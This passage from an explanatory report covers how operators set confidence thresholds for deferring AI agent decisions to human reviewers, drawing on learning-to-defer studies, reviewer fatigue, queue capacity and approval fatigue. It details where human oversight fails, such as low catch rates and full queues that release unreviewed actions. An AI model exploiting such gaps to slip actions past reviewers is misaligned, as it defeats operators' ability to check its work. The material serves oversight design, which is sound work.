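An operator can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting wrong invoices among the real ones. Certifying a rate of at least 92.5% with 95% confidence takes 39 planted errors, all caught. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real mistakes, or the test measures performance on a different task. Alternatively, the operator can audit a random sample of finished cases, whether the agent or a reviewer made the decision, and apply the binomial test to that sample. This bounds the whole-system error rate directly,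 but only while the reviewers stay as careful as they were during the audit.

Reviewers' mistakes can also undermine the threshold if the operator uses their decisions as calibration labels. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the wrong proposals labels the other 518 as right. The error rate on deferred invoices then appears to be 2.7% instead of 20%, and recalibration lowers the threshold.

### Setting the threshold by who is more likely to be right

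The threshold so far has depended only on the agent, but a family of methods called learning to defer also takes the reviewer into account. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces these methods to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. The aim is to minimize the error rate of the whole system, and the best rule is to defer a case exactly when the reviewer is at least as likely as the agent to get it right. If a reviewer is right 98% of the time on every kind of invoice, the agent should act when it is more than 98% sure. If the reviewer is right only 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 90%.

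Review also costs money. Suppose again that a review costs $6 and a wrong payment $400, and that the reviewer catches a share c of wrong proposals and never rejects a right one. If a proposal has a probability p of being wrong, reviewing it saves c × p × $400 on average. The review is worth its cost when

p > 6 / (400 × c).

With a perfect reviewer, this is Chow's rule, and the threshold is 98.5%. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors lowers it to 98.3%, and one who catches 13.6% lowers it to 89%. The agent is no better in the last case, but review catches so few errors that it costs less to let the agent act. The rule minimizes cost but doesn't keep errors below a target. An operator who has promised a low error rate needs better reviewers or an agent that leaves more invoices unpaid.

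A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy scans in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their method therefore estimates the reviewer's current accuracy from recent decisions, using only deferred cases whose right answers later become known. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the deferral rule on how many cases the reviewer has already handled. In tests with simulated reviewers, this beat rules that assumed constant accuracy.

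### When reviewers run out of time

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost of delay in the cost of a review, because each deferred case holds up the ones behind it. If that delay costs $14 on top of the $6 review, the confidence threshold falls from 98.5% to 95%, assuming a perfect reviewer. When the queue is full, the system can't defer and releases the model's answer however low its confidence, so an error bound that relies on deferring doubtful cases no longer holds.

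Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that if reviewers can take only a fixed share of cases, the best rule sends them the cases where their advantage over the agent is largest. These aren't always the cases where the agent is least confident. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of misreading a smudged invoice and the reviewer has a 9% chance. On an invoice in a foreign currency, the agent has a 6% chance of error and the reviewer 1%. If the reviewer has time for only one, they should get the second invoice, although the agent is more confident about it.

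Now suppose the reviewers in the main example have time to check only 1,500 of the 3,000 deferred invoices properly. The 1,500 with the higher scores contain 200 of the 600 wrong proposals. The operator has three options:

| Policy | Agent's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1,500 carefully (90% caught), let the agent pay the rest | 305 | 40 | 345 | 0 |
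| Review all 3,000 in a hurry (50% caught) | 105 | 300 | 405 | 0 |
| Review 1,500 carefully, hold the rest | 105 | 40 | 145 | 1,500 |

The first policy leaves fewer errors than the second if hurrying lowers the catch rate below 60%. But it raises the agent's selective error rate from 1.5% to 3.6%, so an operator who has promised 1.5% can't use it. Holding the rest keeps the promise but makes 1,500 payments late.

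### Fewer reviews, or a review of every high-stakes action

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer is perfect for the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. In a test on 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the agent escalated 64% to 72% of the 125. When the reviewer stayed perfect for 50 reviews, 22% of the dangerous actions got through at the best escalation rate, compared with 39% when the agent escalated everything.

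Turan assumed this fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and the result follows from that assumption. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, which supports the curve's general shape. But their catch rate started at 17%, so fewer prompts would not have made them good reviewers.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for sending a human only uncertain or higher-impact actions, and both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core weakness.

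There is still a good case for having a person review every action that could do serious harm. Such actions are often too rare to certify, as with the credential fields in agents' tool calls, and a high confidence score is weak evidence when the operator has hardly any data on that kind of action. When the possible loss is large, even a mediocre reviewer is worth the $6. On a $50,000 payment with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a reviewer who catches half of such errors saves $125 on average. Despite its own results, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

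The two policies conflict only if the high-stakes category is large. An operator can define the category by what an action could do, such as paying a new account or deleting the only copy of a file, and send every such action to a person whatever its score. The threshold then applies to the remaining actions, with few enough deferrals that reviewers have time for each one. If the category grows until reviewers see hundreds of prompts a day, their approval will again be weak evidence that an action is correct.

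The quality of these reviews matters more than their number. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the expertise to judge the work, and not letting anyone approve an action they benefit from. For a large payment, the reviewer could be a clerk with the purchase order and the supplier's records, ten minutes to compare them, and no pressure to clear the queue.
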